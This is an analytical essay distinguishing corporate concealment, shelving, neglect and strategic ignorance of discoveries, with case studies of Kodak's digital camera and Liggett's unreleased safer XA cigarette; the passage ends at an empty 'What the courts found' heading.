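# Suppression, neglect and the innovator's dilemma: why firms leave their own discoveries unused or untold

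## Three explanations for a discovery that a firm does not use or does not reveal

Firms sometimes make discoveries that their customers never hear about or never get to buy. A company's laboratory learns that a product injures people, or builds something better than the product on sale, and years later somebody finds the evidence in a court file or an old patent. Journalists, lawyers and former employees tend to call all such episodes suppression. They have used the word for the conduct of cigarette makers, drug companies, car manufacturers and, more recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence. But the word covers acts with different motives and different victims, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

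Harrow, an invented firm that sells a sealant for wooden floors, illustrates the three explanations. Its toxicologist finds that fumes from the sealant damage the livers of rats. She sends her report to the president, who locks it in a drawer, and Harrow continues to label the sealant safe for bedrooms. A few years later, Harrow's chemists make a sealant that lasts thirty years instead of five and costs no more to produce. It passes every trial. The directors patent it but neither sell it nor let anyone else do so, because Harrow earns most of its money from repeat coats. Around the same time, two engineers devise a thin coating for bicycle frames. The flooring contractors who buy most of Harrow's output have no use for it, and every year the budget committee finds more profitable uses for the money. Nobody votes against the coating, but the engineers' time for it is cut from a day a week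 to an afternoon, and they eventually resign.

Concealment means that a firm knows of a harmful finding and keeps it from people who would act on it, such as users, regulators or courts, as the president did with the rat study. Shelving means that a firm controls a workable invention but decides not to sell or license it because it would hurt the firm's existing business, as the directors did with the thirty-year sealant. Neglect means that a discovery, like the bicycle coating, gets too little attention, money and status inside the firm, though nobody decides to hide or stop it.

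Economists' standard reason to expect firms to shelve discoveries is the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an incumbent (a firm that already earns money from the old product) gains less from a new product than an entrant (a firm that does not), because the new product partly replaces the incumbent's own sales. An incumbent may also acquire or patent other people's inventions to keep a rival from using them, which is called pre-emption.

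In the United States, shelving an invention is usually legal. Saunders and Levine (2004) recount in *Better, Faster, Cheaper* that the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a patent owner may use an invention or leave it unused "without question of motive", and that Congress later wrote a similar protection into the Patent Act. No comparable rule protects a manufacturer that hides a danger it knows about. Saunders and Levine use the word suppression only when a firm deliberately leaves a patented technology unused and refuses to license it in order to stifle competition, which is roughly what the directors of Harrow did. They accept that a patent can go unused for ordinary reasons, such as high production costs or a newer technology that has overtaken the invention.

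Their own collection shows how hard it is to rule out the ordinary explanations. They found forty documented episodes, studied twenty closely, and gave up trying to predict when firms suppress inventions, because too many factors varied from case to case. They also did not check whether the inventions were any good. One of their examples is a 1936 carburettor that, according to industry observers of the time, would let a car travel more than 200 miles on a gallon of petrol. If it could not, this was not a case of suppression.

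### Two causes of neglect

There are two competing explanations for neglect. The better known is the innovator's dilemma, in which well-run firms underinvest in a new technology because their best customers do not want it yet and its margins are low (Christensen, 1997, *The Innovator's Dilemma*). The other is organisational blindness, in which a firm's routines, structure or beliefs keep its decision-makers from seeing what a finding or technology means.

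In Christensen's theory, managers often see the new technology clearly, though people often retell it as a story about blindness. In his best-known example, the disk-drive maker Seagate had working prototypes of a smaller drive in early 1985, showed them to its customers, and cancelled the programme when they said they wanted more capacity instead. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) contrast the theory with older explanations that blamed managers' faulty thinking or inertia. They argue that incumbents lack the motive to develop the new technology because it promises lower margins, a smaller market and a product that existing customers cannot use. They also complain that popular writers now call almost any established firm in difficulty "disrupted".

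Incumbents do sometimes fail to see an opportunity or a threat. Seagate's people understood the drive but misjudged the market for portable computers, as did the customers they consulted. Christensen and colleagues also allow that incumbents may not even notice an entrant whose buyers never owned the older product.

The Seagate case also strains the definition of neglect, since executives did decide to cancel the small drive. But a project cancelled because it lost out to others for funding still counts as neglect. Seagate's executives wanted the engineers to work on larger drives that would bring in more revenue. If they had cancelled the small drive because they expected it to sell well and reduce their other sales, that would have been shelving.

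Even with good data, it is often hard to establish why a firm left a discovery unused. Kapoor and Klueter (2015), in *Decoding the Adaptability–Rigidity Puzzle*, followed established drug companies from 1989 to 2008 as they took up two new technologies. Monoclonal antibodies are engineered proteins that patients typically take for years, much like ordinary drugs. Gene therapy is often a single treatment. The companies paid for research into both. Kapoor and Klueter found that research in the companies' own laboratories led to drug development for antibodies, but they found no such effect for gene therapy, which advanced only when the companies formed alliances or bought start-ups. So the gene therapy projects had research funding but stalled when a manager had to commit to a product.

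Kapoor and Klueter attribute this to managers' incentives, their beliefs about what would sell, and the way firms allocate resources, which is a mixture of Christensen's mechanism and blindness. But they also note that a one-time injection for haemophilia would threaten a market in replacement proteins worth $6.5 billion a year. A manager who held back gene therapy to protect that market was shelving it, but a table of which projects went forward would not distinguish him from a manager who doubted the therapy.

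### Findings and inventions

Concealment means hiding a finding, which is a fact about the world, such as the effect of Harrow's fumes on the liver. Shelving means leaving an invention unused, where an invention is a thing or method that does something new. When a firm hides a finding about its product, it stops people from protecting themselves. The family with the sealed bedroom floor would have opened a window or bought another brand. When a firm shelves an invention, people miss a benefit but are no worse off than before, because they still have the five-year sealant they were already using.

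Patents make the contrast sharper, since an inventor must publish an invention to patent it. Anyone can read about Harrow's thirty-year sealant but nobody else may make it, whereas others could act on the rat study if they were able to read it.

This difference in kind does not settle which act does more damage. Saunders and Levine describe a protein, invented by a scientist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that looked likely to make the anaemia drug EPO work at lower doses. The laboratory offered it to Amgen, which held the main patents on EPO. In an informal 1998 email, the laboratory's licensing officer wrote that Amgen was not interested because patients would then need less of the drug, and that the invention could have saved hundreds of thousands of children. If she was right, more people died because this invention went unused than have died because of most hidden reports.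 Her claim is quite doubtful, though, because the evidence is that email and her job was to license the protein. The case also does not quite meet the definition of shelving, because Amgen declined to buy the protein and so never controlled it.

### When nobody runs the test

Suppose Harrow's toxicologist had proposed the rat study and the president had refused to pay for it. There would have been no report to lock in a drawer. This is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to test or ask so that no unwelcome finding exists.

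In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner explains why a manufacturer might sensibly choose not to study the dangers of its products. Under American liability law, as she describes it, a person who falls ill decades after exposure must produce scientific research that links the product to the illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If it does none, usually nobody else does either, and the claim fails. If it does the research and finds a danger, it has supplied the plaintiff's evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it from liability.

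Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than eighty per cent of chemicals in commerce. The figure is nearly thirty years old. It also shows only that the tests are missing, which could have happened because manufacturers feared the results or because they never considered testing. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of a decision, such as a proposal for a study, a laboratory's price quote or a reply turning the study down.

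Not all ignorance is deliberate. Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer, and illustrates the first kind with an example from another legal scholar, Thomas McGarity. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical at human exposure levels gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, a researcher would have to dose three million animals, keep three million more for comparison, and look after all of them for up to two years. A firm that does not run this experiment is not deliberately avoiding the answer.

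Criminal courts face the same tactic, and may treat a deliberate effort to avoid learning that one's conduct is criminal as if it were knowledge. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) defends this doctrine on the ground that people could otherwise escape punishment by taking care not to find out. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) similarly calls for civil liability rules that would make corporations investigate what they deliberately avoid knowing.

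Sociologists use the phrase "strategic ignorance" more widely. McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, treats ignorance as an asset that helps institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. In an interview with the magazine New Humanist, she included companies that hid evidence of environmental harm among her examples. In the narrower sense, those companies were concealing what they knew, because someone there had the evidence. McGoey also said in the interview that the most successful cases are never detected, which applies to both senses. Researchers can therefore study only cases in which something leaked, a court ordered a firm to hand over its files, or an employee talked.

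### Five questions to put to a case

Five questions do most of the work of telling these explanations apart.

1. What did the firm find or invent?
2. Who knew, and when?
3. What did the firm decide, and why?
4. What did it keep, and from whom?
5. Would a firm without the old business have acted differently?

Test results, prototypes and patents show what the firm had, provided somebody checks that the test was sound or the invention worked. Dated memos and meeting attendance lists show who knew. The dates matter because people mostly recognise suppression in hindsight, as Saunders and Levine observe, and can easily assume that a manager in 1985 knew what everyone had learned by 1995.

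It is hard to establish why a firm did not use or reveal a discovery. Budgets show where money went but not why. Witnesses can give reasons, but they are often defending themselves or settling a score, so a memo that its writer never expected a court to read is better evidence. Saunders and Levine list refusals to license, takeovers of competitors and baseless patent suits among the tell-tale signs of suppression, but warn that none of these predicts it. Researchers can learn what a firm kept back by comparing its internal papers with its labels, press releases and filings to regulators.

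What rivals did, especially new entrants, is evidence of how a firm without the old business would have acted. If an entrant took up the same idea and prospered, the incumbent's position probably shaped its choice. If firms with no old business to protect also passed it over, the idea may have been poor. Their inaction is not evidence of a poor idea if the incumbent held a patent, because they could not have used the idea anyway.

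| Explanation | What was there? | Who knew? | What decision, and why? | What did the firm keep back? | Would an entrant differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A finding of harm | Identifiable people, before outsiders did | To withhold it, for fear of lawsuits, regulation or lost sales | The finding, from users, regulators or courts | Yes: it has no sales of the harmful product to protect |
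| Shelving | An invention that works | Senior managers, who expect it to sell | Not to sell or license it, to protect existing sales | The product, from buyers; the patent may be public | Yes: it would sell the invention |
| Neglect through the innovator's dilemma | A technology that the main customers do not want yet | Engineers and executives alike | To spend on lines with larger sales and margins | Nothing on purpose | Yes: it would look for new customers |
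| Neglect through organisational blindness | A finding or invention whose meaning decision-makers miss | Some staff, often low in rank | None, or one that rests on a wrong picture | Nothing on purpose | Only if its routines and beliefs differ |
| Strategic ignorance | A suspicion and no test | People who could have ordered the test | Not to test, because a result could bring liability | Nothing beyond the suspicion | Perhaps: it faces the same law but has no past sales to answer for |

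Shelving and the innovator's dilemma have the same entry in the last column, so an entrant's success does not show which one occurred. The firm's sales forecast can distinguish them. A high forecast followed by a refusal to sell points to shelving, because managers who shelve an invention expect it to succeed at the firm's expense. A low forecast points to Christensen's dilemma, in which managers expect the invention to earn too little to bother with. This doesn't hold if someone lowered the forecast to get the decision they wanted.

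Some events fit two rows. Suppose Harrow's thirty-year sealant also gives off no fumes. To advertise that, Harrow would have to explain what was wrong with the old one, so the president might shelve the new invention mainly to conceal the finding in his drawer. The explanation can also change over time. A project may go without resources for years because nobody cares about it, then get a formal veto once a director notices what it would do to the main product.

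"The firm knew" is shorthand, too. Harrow's toxicologist knows about the rats, while the sales manager who tells a customer that the sealant is safe may believe it. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, object to treating an organisation as one mind with one strategy. They describe departments, ranks and careers, and people who avoid awkward facts for reasons as small as comfort or thinking it is somebody else's job. They treat wilful ignorance as a matter of degree, with no sharp line in practice between it and blindness. They also cite research on HIV clinics that split knowledge into separate parts so that outsiders could not get the full picture. An ordinary division of labour can scatter knowledge in the same way without anyone intending it. Concealment is the likelier explanation if Harrow's lawyers told the toxicologist to send her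 reports only to them, but the explanation is blindness if she filed them where every department files its reports and nobody opened the folder.

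## Kodak's digital camera and why the three explanations get merged

Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography for most of the twentieth century by selling cameras cheaply and making its profit on film. In the popular story, one of its engineers invented the digital camera in 1975 and his bosses buried it because it used no film. Other companies then took the market, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. The headline of Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* ends with the claim that his bosses "never let it see the light of day".

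The engineer, Steven Sasson, did use almost those words, but about a different camera, which he and a colleague built in 1989. Kodak declined to sell either camera, but for different reasons, and popular accounts often apply the 1989 reason to the 1975 camera.

### The 1975 prototype

Kodak hired Sasson in 1973, and his supervisor asked whether he could do anything useful with a charge-coupled device, a light-sensitive chip that Bell Labs had developed in 1969. By December 1975 he had built a portable camera around one, using a lens from a parts bin and a cassette recorder for memory. In PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he recalls that nobody had asked for a camera or even knew he was making one. The camera was the size of a toaster and took 23 seconds to write a picture to tape. A separate player needed another 30 seconds to show the picture on a television set,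 in black and white, at 100 by 100 pixels.

During 1976 Sasson demonstrated the camera to groups of Kodak engineers and executives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Digital Photography*. They asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way and when consumers would be able to. Sasson had already asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match the poorest consumer film, and they had said two million for colour. His camera had ten thousand. To answer the second question, he used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. A two-hundredfold increase takes between seven and eight doublings, or roughly fifteen years, and Sasson estimated fifteen to twenty.

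Senior managers knew about the camera within months, but it was then a demonstration, many years from being a product. They decided to patent it but not to sell it. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) gives the fullest account of their reasons. This history draws mainly on newspapers, business and trade magazines and securities analysts' reports, along with some company papers. The managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they thought the pictures too coarse and the camera too expensive.

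Sasson remembers fear as well. He told PetaPixel that his invention gave managers "a very scary look at what could be possible", because everything Kodak sold depended on film and paper. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), an earlier draft of their history, reports that in the late 1970s someone asked Douglass Harvey, the head of Sasson's division, whether the work should continue. "Yes, and I hope you will fail," he replied. His reply is the best evidence for the popular story, but it also counts against it, because he was approving the work.

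Sasson told the New York Times in 2008 that Kodak's management had called the camera cute and told him not to tell anyone about it. Asking for secrecy is ordinary caution in a company about to apply for a patent, since in many countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to one. Kodak filed in May 1977, naming Sasson and his manager, Gareth Lloyd, as the inventors. The United States granted the patent in December 1978, and from then on anyone could read in *Electronic still camera* (Lloyd and Sasson, 1978) how the chip captured a scene and the tape stored it. The design was therefore secret for about three years, and nobody was harmed by not knowing about it.

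Sony had no film business to protect, so its conduct is a fair guide to what Kodak might have done without one. In August 1981 Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera that recorded pictures on a floppy disk, and estimated its price at about $660. The camera reached American shops six years later at $4,000, and by then Sony was aiming it at newspapers. Canon had brought out a similar camera the year before for $2,595. Canon's colour printer cost another $6,500, and a reviewer compared its output to photographs on low-quality newsprint. Four out of five film cameras in use in the 1980s cost less than $50 and took much sharper pictures.

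Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute Sony's delay to price, poor image quality and the effort to agree on a standard disk. In their 2022 draft, they also suggested that Kodak had "arguably" held its rivals back in 1982 by demonstrating a machine that showed film photographs on a television, but this idea does not appear in the published article. Kodak's patent might also have deterred competitors, though Sony still built a prototype.

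None of the three explanations fits the 1975 decision well. Kodak had no harmful finding to conceal, and it could not shelve a product that did not yet work well enough to sell. It did not neglect the technology either, because 22 researchers had been working on electronic sensors since 1972, and they produced a working one in 1979.

### The 1989 camera

In 1986 Kodak built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels, over a hundred times as many as Sasson's prototype had. In 1989 Sasson and Robert Hills made a camera with a memory card and image compression. Business Insider describes the camera as similar to the ones on the market today. Kodak's marketing department resisted it. Sasson says he was told that Kodak could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would reduce film sales.

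If that is right, Kodak shelved the 1989 camera. But the evidence is mostly one man's recollection, given to the New York Times in 2015, and he had reason to feel slighted. A memo or sales forecast from 1989 would be much better evidence. In 1987 Kodak launched a range of equipment for electronic pictures, including players and a device for sending images by telephone, but no camera. Vinokurova and Kapoor mention in a footnote that Kodak had developed one and never marketed it, which is a little independent support, though they give no reason.

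Kodak's later sales complicate Sasson's account. The company would not sell a digital camera in 1989, but in 1991 it began to sell the DCS, which attached Kodak electronics to the body of a Nikon film camera. The DCS cost between $20,000 and $25,000, and Kodak had sold 974 by 1994. Perhaps marketing had rejected only the 1989 model, or had changed its mind. The film sales lost to 974 cameras would have been tiny for a company of Kodak's size, so anyone who rejected the 1989 camera to protect film was either overestimating demand or worrying about the cheaper cameras that would follow.

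A firm with no film business would probably have put the 1989 camera on sale. Sony and Canon were already selling cameras with fewer than 400,000 pixels, and they would surely have wanted Kodak's sensor.

### Kodak's digital business and its patents

Kodak later spent heavily on digital photography, and investors complained that it spent too much. In 1992 the securities analyst Ty Govatos wrote that the company's "10-year panic in electronic photography" was costing it $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses. Two years later Kodak made the QuickTake 100 for Apple, which sold 80,000 in its first year. In 2004 and 2005 Kodak sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. But the digital business did not break even until 2003, and within a few years phones with good cameras had destroyed most of its market.

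Willy Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), he calls the criticism that the company compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown". He is defending his own record, but the camera sales support him. He also concedes that Kodak's managers did not fully recognise what digital pictures would do to photo printing, which is a case of organisational blindness, and that for many years they avoided talking publicly about film's decline for fear of hastening it.

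That silence about film is the closest Kodak came to concealment. Investors and the shops that sold film had an interest in knowing, but they could learn a good deal without Kodak's help, since a securities analyst had called the electronic camera a threat by 1985.

Kodak's digital camera patent was filed in 1977 and granted in 1978, so it would have expired by 1997 at the latest, not in 2007 as Business Insider says when it claims the patent earned Kodak billions. Kodak did earn over $3 billion from licensing between 2003 and 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lowballing of Kodak's Patent Portfolio*, but this was income from all its intellectual property. One of its most valuable patents, which covered a way of previewing pictures on a camera's screen, was ruled invalid by the US International Trade Commission in July 2012, according to Fortune's *Bankrupt Kodak loses a key Apple patent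 ruling* (2012). During its bankruptcy Kodak raised a further $527 million by selling and licensing its digital imaging patents, according to PIworld's *Kodak Completes Sale of Digital Imaging Patents*. Kodak was charging its rivals for the technology, whereas a firm that wanted to suppress it would have refused to license it.

### Why the merged story persists

People judge what somebody intended partly by whether the result was bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), for which he questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a vice-president who tells the company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.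 When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82 per cent said yes. The others read the same story except that the programme would help the environment. Only 23 per cent of them said the chairman had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories.

The result has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, and found a somewhat bigger difference than Knobe had. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen (2006), in *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, found the same pattern in preschool children.

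There is less agreement about what it means. Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Adams and Steadman (2004), in *Intentional Action in Ordinary Language*, suggest that people say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, because "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argues that people treat a cost as something one accepts on purpose to get a benefit, and that morality is irrelevant. He told people about a man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. Nearly all of them said he intentionally paid an extra dollar for it, but fewer than half said he intentionally got the free cup that came with it.

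Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?*, let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did, including that he knowingly harmed the environment. Given that choice, people seldom said that he had harmed it intentionally. This is the most useful result for judging companies, because it suggests that people can tell knowing from intending when the answers include both, whereas "Did Kodak bury the digital camera?" allows only yes or no.

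Knobe's chairman is an imperfect model for Kodak's managers. The chairman knows that the harm will follow, while the managers were guessing about a market many years away. A late digital camera is also a much smaller harm than a damaged environment, so the effect may be weaker in Kodak's case.

Hindsight also favours the popular story. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who had learned that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski found something similar when they asked people to judge a city's precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify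 further precautions, but most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not taking them.

Anyone who hears about Sasson's demonstrations today knows that digital cameras replaced film and that Kodak went bankrupt. The executives in the room had a grainy picture on a television and an estimate of fifteen to twenty years. They took the estimate seriously. The 2022 draft by Vinokurova and Kapoor describes a 1978 Kodak forecast that digital technology would replace film sometime in the 2000s, and digital cameras did overtake film cameras in 2002. The forecast gave Kodak good reason not to rush a camera into the shops in 1980, although in hindsight its accuracy looks incriminating because it shows that the company knew.

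The popular story also treats Kodak as a person with one mind. Alvesson and colleagues complain that people do this with organisations generally, and ordinary language encourages it. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, found that people are comfortable saying that a corporation intends or believes something, but not that it feels joy. In 1989 Kodak had no single intention about digital cameras. Its marketing department was resisting Sasson's camera while other parts of the company worked on professional models, starting from one that its government business had built for the military in 1987. The claim that Kodak knew and refused therefore combines one group's knowledge with another group's refusal.

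The word "suppressed" adds to the confusion. It can mean that Kodak hid the camera, refused to sell it or gave it too little money, and someone who has shown one of these can easily seem to have shown the others. "The digital camera" is also ambiguous, since it may mean Sasson's 1975 device, the 1989 model or the kind people later bought. The fact-checking site Snopes does better than most. It rates the claim that Kodak hid the invention a "Mixture" and notes that the 1975 device was not ready for the market. But it then quotes the refusal to sell for fear of losing film sales without mentioning that this was in 1989.

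People have some reason to suspect Kodak, however. Companies have hidden what they knew about their products, and the cigarette maker Liggett both concealed a harmful finding and shelved a safer product. Knowing about Liggett should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a cover-up at Kodak. A lack of incriminating papers is not very reassuring either, if McGoey is right that the most successful cases never come to light.

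Such a suspicion is worth investigating, and Vinokurova and Kapoor have done so for Kodak. They read annual reports, speeches, technical reports and the employee newspaper, and interviewed 23 former executives and technologists. The interviewees had spent an average of nearly 24 years at Kodak and may have wanted to defend it, which is one reason the historians checked their memories against documents. Vinokurova and Kapoor found plenty of worry about losing film sales, but also decades of spending on digital technology. They conclude that fear of losing film sales cannot by itself explain Kodak's decline, though they think it probably played a part in some decisions.

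### What the merger costs

People who attribute every unused discovery to suppression usually call for disclosure. Disclosure is the right remedy when a firm has hidden a danger, but it does not give a discovery the money and status it lacks inside the firm. It would have made almost no difference to Kodak's camera, because the design was public from December 1978 and competitors still took years to sell anything similar.

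Reorganisation can help a firm develop a discovery that does not suit its main business. In the 1990s Kodak gave its digital work a separate division, free of the film business's factories and habits, and the division built a leading position in digital cameras. Harrow, the invented sealant maker, could have rescued its bicycle coating in the same way, by giving the two engineers their own budget and customers. Reorganisation would not prevent concealment, however. Even if the toxicologist had run her own division, Harrow's president could still have locked her rat study in his drawer. Preventing that would have required a legal duty to report the study and a penalty for failing to do so.

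Shelving needs a different remedy, such as a rule that makes patent owners license inventions they will not use. American law mostly lets owners refuse to license. Such a rule might have helped with the 1989 camera, if another company had wanted to make it, but not with the 1975 prototype, which nobody could yet have turned into a camera that consumers would buy.

Merging the explanations can also do harm inside a company. If Harvey's remark and the 1978 forecast count as proof of a cover-up, a cautious lawyer will advise managers not to write such things down, or not to commission the forecast at all. That would push the firm towards strategic ignorance. A firm that really has hidden an injury can also use the confusion in its defence. Harrow's president could tell a court that his company, like Kodak, was only slow to see what it had, and a jury used to describing both cases with the same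 word might believe him.

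## Liggett's safer cigarette: a harmful finding concealed and a product shelved

Liggett & Myers was a smaller American cigarette company that made Chesterfield and Lark. From 1954 to about 1979 it paid for research into why cigarette smoke gave mice cancer, and its scientists developed a cigarette, known internally as XA, whose smoke caused far fewer tumours in mice. Liggett never sold it. Over the same years the company denied, in court and in public, that mouse tests could show anything about human disease, and its lawyers saw that it could not keep up this denial if it sold XA.

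### The mouse tests

In 1953 Ernest Wynder and two colleagues painted tar condensed from cigarette smoke onto the skin of mice, and tumours grew there. A year later Liggett hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to investigate the supposed link between smoking and cancer. According to Saunders and Levine, the consultants repeated the painting tests and got the same result.

The researchers traced the tumours mainly to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when tobacco burns. They mixed several hundred materials into tobacco and burned the mixtures to see which left the least of these compounds in the tar. The metal palladium worked best. According to *Project XA*, an entry in the SourceWatch wiki, palladium makes tobacco burn more completely, and nitrate salts strengthened the effect. Mice painted with tar from the treated tobacco developed up to 88 per cent fewer benign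 tumours and up to 100 per cent fewer cancerous ones than mice painted with tar from ordinary cigarettes.

Those figures come from an undated, confidential memo by Liggett's lawyers. Minority-party staff in the House of Representatives obtained it with other papers from the company's legal files and published them in the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997). The lawyers wrote that "some major health benefits can be predicted" for the palladium cigarette.

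Estimates of the cost vary. Saunders and Levine give $10 million for the research on mice, the lawyers' memo gives $13 million for biological testing up to the end of 1978, and SourceWatch gives $15 million over twelve years. The figures probably cover different periods and activities, but even the lowest is too much for Liggett to have spent on a project it was neglecting.

### James Mold's account

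The main witness is James Mold, Liggett's assistant director of research. He said that after 1975 a lawyer had to attend every meeting about XA, and that the lawyers collected everyone's notes afterwards. Staff had to send all their paperwork on the project to the law department. Mold and his colleagues wrote a scientific paper about their results, but the lawyers ordered him not to publish it. According to SourceWatch's *Thomas Mold*, which evidently describes the same man, he learned in 1979 that the company's executives had voted, on legal advice, not to produce the cigarette.

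Sending everything to the law department could help Liggett keep its research from opponents in lawsuits. American courts generally cannot make a company reveal confidential requests for legal advice. Sending a laboratory result to a lawyer does not in itself give the result that protection, but an opponent who has never heard of it will have trouble asking for it.

Mold gave two reasons for the decision. Managers thought that selling XA would "seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes". Liggett's president had told him that someone at Philip Morris, the industry's leading company, had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it brought out such a product. Saunders and Levine describe an agreement among the cigarette companies not to disclose damaging information about smoking and health, which selling XA would have broken.

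### Why selling XA would have revealed the finding

Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, described the legal danger in a draft memo in October 1977. In two recent lawsuits, Liggett had argued that mouse-painting tests were invalid, partly because nobody had replicated them. If the company advertised that its treated tobacco gave mice 80 per cent fewer cancerous tumours, Greer wrote, it would have "obliterated its defense". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, would also require Liggett to prove the claim, perhaps at a public hearing. Liggett might then have to put stronger warnings on its existing brands. Greer warned that the resulting lawsuits could bring "infinite liability".

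American courts have a rule meant to ease this fear. If a guest falls on a dark staircase and the owner then installs a light, the guest usually cannot use the light as evidence that the owner had been careless. But the law professor Daniel Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, calls the rule "riddled with exceptions". One exception lets a plaintiff use the improvement to show that a safer product was feasible, so a smoker could have used XA to argue that Liggett should have improved Chesterfields years earlier.

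Most manufacturers would still fix a known danger, because otherwise they would have to pay for every future injury. Tobacco companies had less to fear from future customers' lawsuits. Smokers knew that cigarettes were risky, which made it hard for them to sue, and a company cannot be at fault for failing to make a safer cigarette if none is possible. Selling XA would have shown that one was possible, so Liggett was better protected while the cigarette stayed off the market.

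Liggett's lawyers had seen a similar problem in 1963, when the company wanted to write to doctors about the filter on its Lark cigarettes. The filter removed gases that make it harder for the lungs to clean themselves. A company lawyer, Fred Haas, objected that doctors would rightly conclude that Liggett now thought its animal experiments applied to people, when it had told courts the opposite. Liggett still used the filter. Perhaps it could also have sold XA without explaining the palladium, but smokers would then have had little reason to choose it.

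Arrow's replacement effect explains little here. Liggett was struggling, and the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the company had once seen XA as the salvation of its dying business. Most of the customers for a successful XA would have come from larger competitors. But XA threatened Liggett's defence against lawsuits from people who had already smoked its other brands for decades. A new company with no such smokers would probably have sold the cigarette, but Liggett's patent prevented this.

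### How strong the evidence is

Much of this account comes from people who were suing cigarette companies. Saunders and Levine took Mold's statements from San Francisco's 1996 complaint against the industry, for which the city's lawyers presumably chose the most damaging passages. The committee staff were also making a case against the industry, as their report's title indicates.

The Greer memo is much better evidence, because its author wanted to protect Liggett and did not expect outsiders to read it. It supports Mold's account of why the lawyers opposed XA. It does not prove that the executives followed their advice for the same reason, though they very probably did. Lawyers working for R.J. Reynolds, another competitor, wrote in the mid-1980s that Liggett had cancelled XA because it feared lawsuits and was under pressure from its competitors. These lawyers had no motive to help Liggett's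 opponents, but they may have been relying on Mold's account.

The evidence for a threat is weaker. Two men recalled pressure from competitors, but neither had witnessed it, and they named different companies. Mold was repeating what his president had told him about a remark by somebody at Philip Morris. Lawrence Meyer, a former outside lawyer for Liggett, later testified for the state of Washington in its case against the industry. According to *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, a newspaper report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, Meyer said Greer had told him of a warning from a lawyer at Brown & Williamson. Meyer sometimes seemed unsure about calling it a threat, and Greer had died in 1985.

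Givelber doubts that fear of lawsuits alone kept safer cigarettes off the market. Companies worried that praising one brand's safety would make smokers of other brands quit, and that health claims would lead the government to regulate cigarettes as drugs. Public health groups also opposed the idea of a safer cigarette. When R.J. Reynolds later developed Premier, which heated tobacco without burning it, the American Medical Association campaigned for the government to regulate it as a drug-delivery device. These are good points about the industry, but the Liggett papers are mostly about liability.

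It is also uncertain whether XA would have saved lives. According to SourceWatch, Mold said that it eliminated carcinogenic activity and that consumer tests had shown it to be commercially acceptable. But the cancer tests were on mouse skin, which reveals little about heart disease or emphysema. Givelber cites a 1991 summary in which R.J. Reynolds concluded that only a cigarette that did not burn tobacco would eliminate "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for causing cancer. XA might still have made smoking less dangerous, but it might also have led to deaths by persuading some smokers not to quit. Liggett's managers had enough evidence to believe that the cigarette worked, which makes this a case of shelving, but nobody can say how many people the decision harmed.

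### The patent and the denial

Liggett patented its process, and the application described the mouse results. Journalists reported that a cigarette company had admitted for the first time that smoking caused cancer. Liggett responded in a press release that nobody could draw conclusions about human cancer from laboratory mice, and that nobody had ever established that smoking caused cancer in people.

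Anyone who read the patent could therefore learn about the tumours, and Wynder's original experiment, which showed that tar gave mice cancer, had been public since 1953. But Liggett withheld the scientists' paper and its lawyers' opinion that the new cigarette would benefit health, and it publicly denied what those lawyers thought likely. A smoker who heard about the patent on the news would also have heard Liggett say that it meant nothing.

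The courts had more reason to complain. If Saunders and Levine are right about the consultants' work, Liggett had already replicated the mouse tests when it argued in the two lawsuits that nobody had. The trial lawyers may not have known this, but Greer clearly knew by October 1977 that the company had its own mouse results.

### What the courts found

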